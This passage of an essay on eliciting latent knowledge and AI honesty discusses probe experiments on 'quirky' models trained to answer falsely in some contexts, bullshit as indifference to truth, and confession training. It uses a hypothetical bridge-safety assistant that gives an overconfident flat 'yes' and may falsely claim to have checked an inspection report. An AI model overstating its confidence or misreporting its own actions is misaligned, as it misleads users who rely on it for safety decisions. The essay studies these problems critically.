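Varied answers don't prove it either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers varied more, and gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state only as a source of randomness, to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. The assistant's split between yes and no could likewise come from picking among the conclusions a reader might draw from a vague inspection report.

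### Whether there must be a belief to elicit

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge presupposes that the model has information that guides its predictions, but not that it has a full belief in the philosophers' sense. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. They have no formal definition of knowledge, and think the failures they describe are clear enough without one. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the information in such a case is available for predicting the video but not for answering the question.

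In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or prompt. They recovered it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that looked at its internal states, and they did not have to decide whether the model believed anything about the word.

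Fragmented information is harder to report. Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to have many internal models, in a "complicated and fuzzy mess", and they leave this for later. They also set aside questions with no clear answer, such as whether something assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry. The question about the bridge does have a clear answer, since the bridge either can or can't carry the lorry, but the assistant's information is divided. If the assistant treats the bridge as strong when it plans routes and as weak when a question mentions danger, reporting either view alone would mislead the dispatcher. A good report would describe both and identify the one that guided the decision he is asking about.

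If the 55% assistant has no such information, the correct result is that there is nothing to elicit. A method that always produces an answer would get this wrong, so it matters that *MechELK* (2026) measures how often a method reports latent knowledge in cases where there is none.

### Models trained to give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when checking Bob's sums, a model would accept a total whose first digit was one too high.

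The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict what the model was about to say would have followed Bob's mistakes, but most probes at the middle layers tracked the truth. The best kind recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. At later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's false output, so an auditor who chose the wrong layer could mistake that output for the model's knowledge.

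These models weren't clearly lying, because several sets of questions ask what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?" If Bob is always wrong in the same way, a model that answers falsely about the city is correctly reporting what Bob thinks. The result supports the narrower claim that information about the truth can persist in contexts where the model outputs something else. Training taught each model the right answer as well as the wrong one, so the experiment can't show what a probe would find in a model with no settled answer.

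### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers would call the assistant's flat yes bullshit, which is arguably worse than a lie. Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* that a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues applied this idea to ChatGPT, arguing that its mistakes are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations because its purpose is to produce convincing text, not to convey truths. They are most confident that ChatGPT produces bullshit in a weak sense, meaning text produced without concern for truth and without a plan to mislead anyone. Bullshit in this sense requires no belief about the subject.

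Whether this description fits the 55% assistant depends on how its answers change with the facts, which the dispatcher can test by varying the weight. If the assistant says yes 55% of the time for both a bicycle and a forty-tonne lorry, its answers can fairly be called "indifferent". But if it says yes 99% of the time for the bicycle and 3% for the lorry, its answers track the truth, and the split at ten tonnes reflects a borderline case. Hicks and colleagues' argument from the purpose of the system applies equally to both assistants. It is also a better fit for a model that has only been pretrained than for one whose developers rewarded it for accuracy.

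The assistant that follows the facts still misleads the dispatcher, because "Yes, it's safe" sounds the same whether the facts make safety 55% or 99% likely. The assistant overstates how well the facts support its answer, which a rule against unjustified confidence would prohibit.

### Reporting the instability

The assistant could avoid that fault by telling the dispatcher that it has no settled view. It could say that it answers yes 55% of the time, which the dispatcher's hundred conversations confirm. This describes the assistant's answers and doesn't establish that there is a 55% chance that the bridge is safe. The dispatcher can still act on it by sending the lorry another way or asking an engineer.

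Like any count of a model's answers, the 55% also depends on settings such as temperature. To report honestly, the assistant would have to explain how it picked its words, or leave out the number and say only that its answer is unreliable.

The assistant also can't see its other conversations, so it would have to learn in some other way that it wavers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside a model that can draw on the model's internal states to reveal what the model knows. The human simulator is a danger here too, since such a persona might learn to write whatever its trainers expect a candid model to admit. More simply, the firm's software could ask the assistant the question twenty times and tell the dispatcher how often it gave each answer. The dispatcher would then have an accurate report of the instability, but it would come from the software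 and require no insight by the assistant into itself.

### Standards and records in place of beliefs

People judge some reports honest without asking what the reporter believes. A weather service that publishes a 70% chance of rain is honest if its usual procedure produced that figure, even if no forecaster there has a credence of 0.7. It is dishonest if it lowered the figure to 70% to please a minister.

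The firm could hold its assistant to a procedure in the same way. Suppose the assistant may give a flat answer only if at least 19 of 20 trial answers agree, and must otherwise say that it is unsure. An assistant that says yes 55% of the time would meet that threshold about once in 9,000 attempts, while one that says yes 99% of the time would meet it about 98% of the time. The flat yes in the dispatcher's conversation would break the rule, and so would relaxing the rule when a contract is at stake.

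On this view, honesty means following one rule whoever is asking and whatever they want to hear, which doesn't require a determinate belief. The weakness is that a consistent falsehood would also count as honest. An assistant trained to overstate the safety of one county's bridges would give the same answer twenty times out of twenty. A firm relying on the assistant would still need to check some of its answers against the actual condition of the bridges.

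A model's conduct is easier to check than its beliefs because conduct leaves records. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate account of whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, separately from the answer, so that admitting a fault would not reduce the model's reward for the answer. If a model says it ran or skipped a test, a log of its actions can show whether that is true.

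Suppose the 55% assistant writes, "Yes, it's safe. I checked the latest inspection report." There may be no fact about whether it believes the first sentence, but the log shows whether it opened the report. If it didn't, the second sentence is false, and the assistant could have known this if its actions were still in its context. The false sentence could be a mistake, so the log alone doesn't prove that the assistant tried to deceive. But the dispatcher can check that part of the answer against the log, and if it is false, he has reason to distrust the rest.
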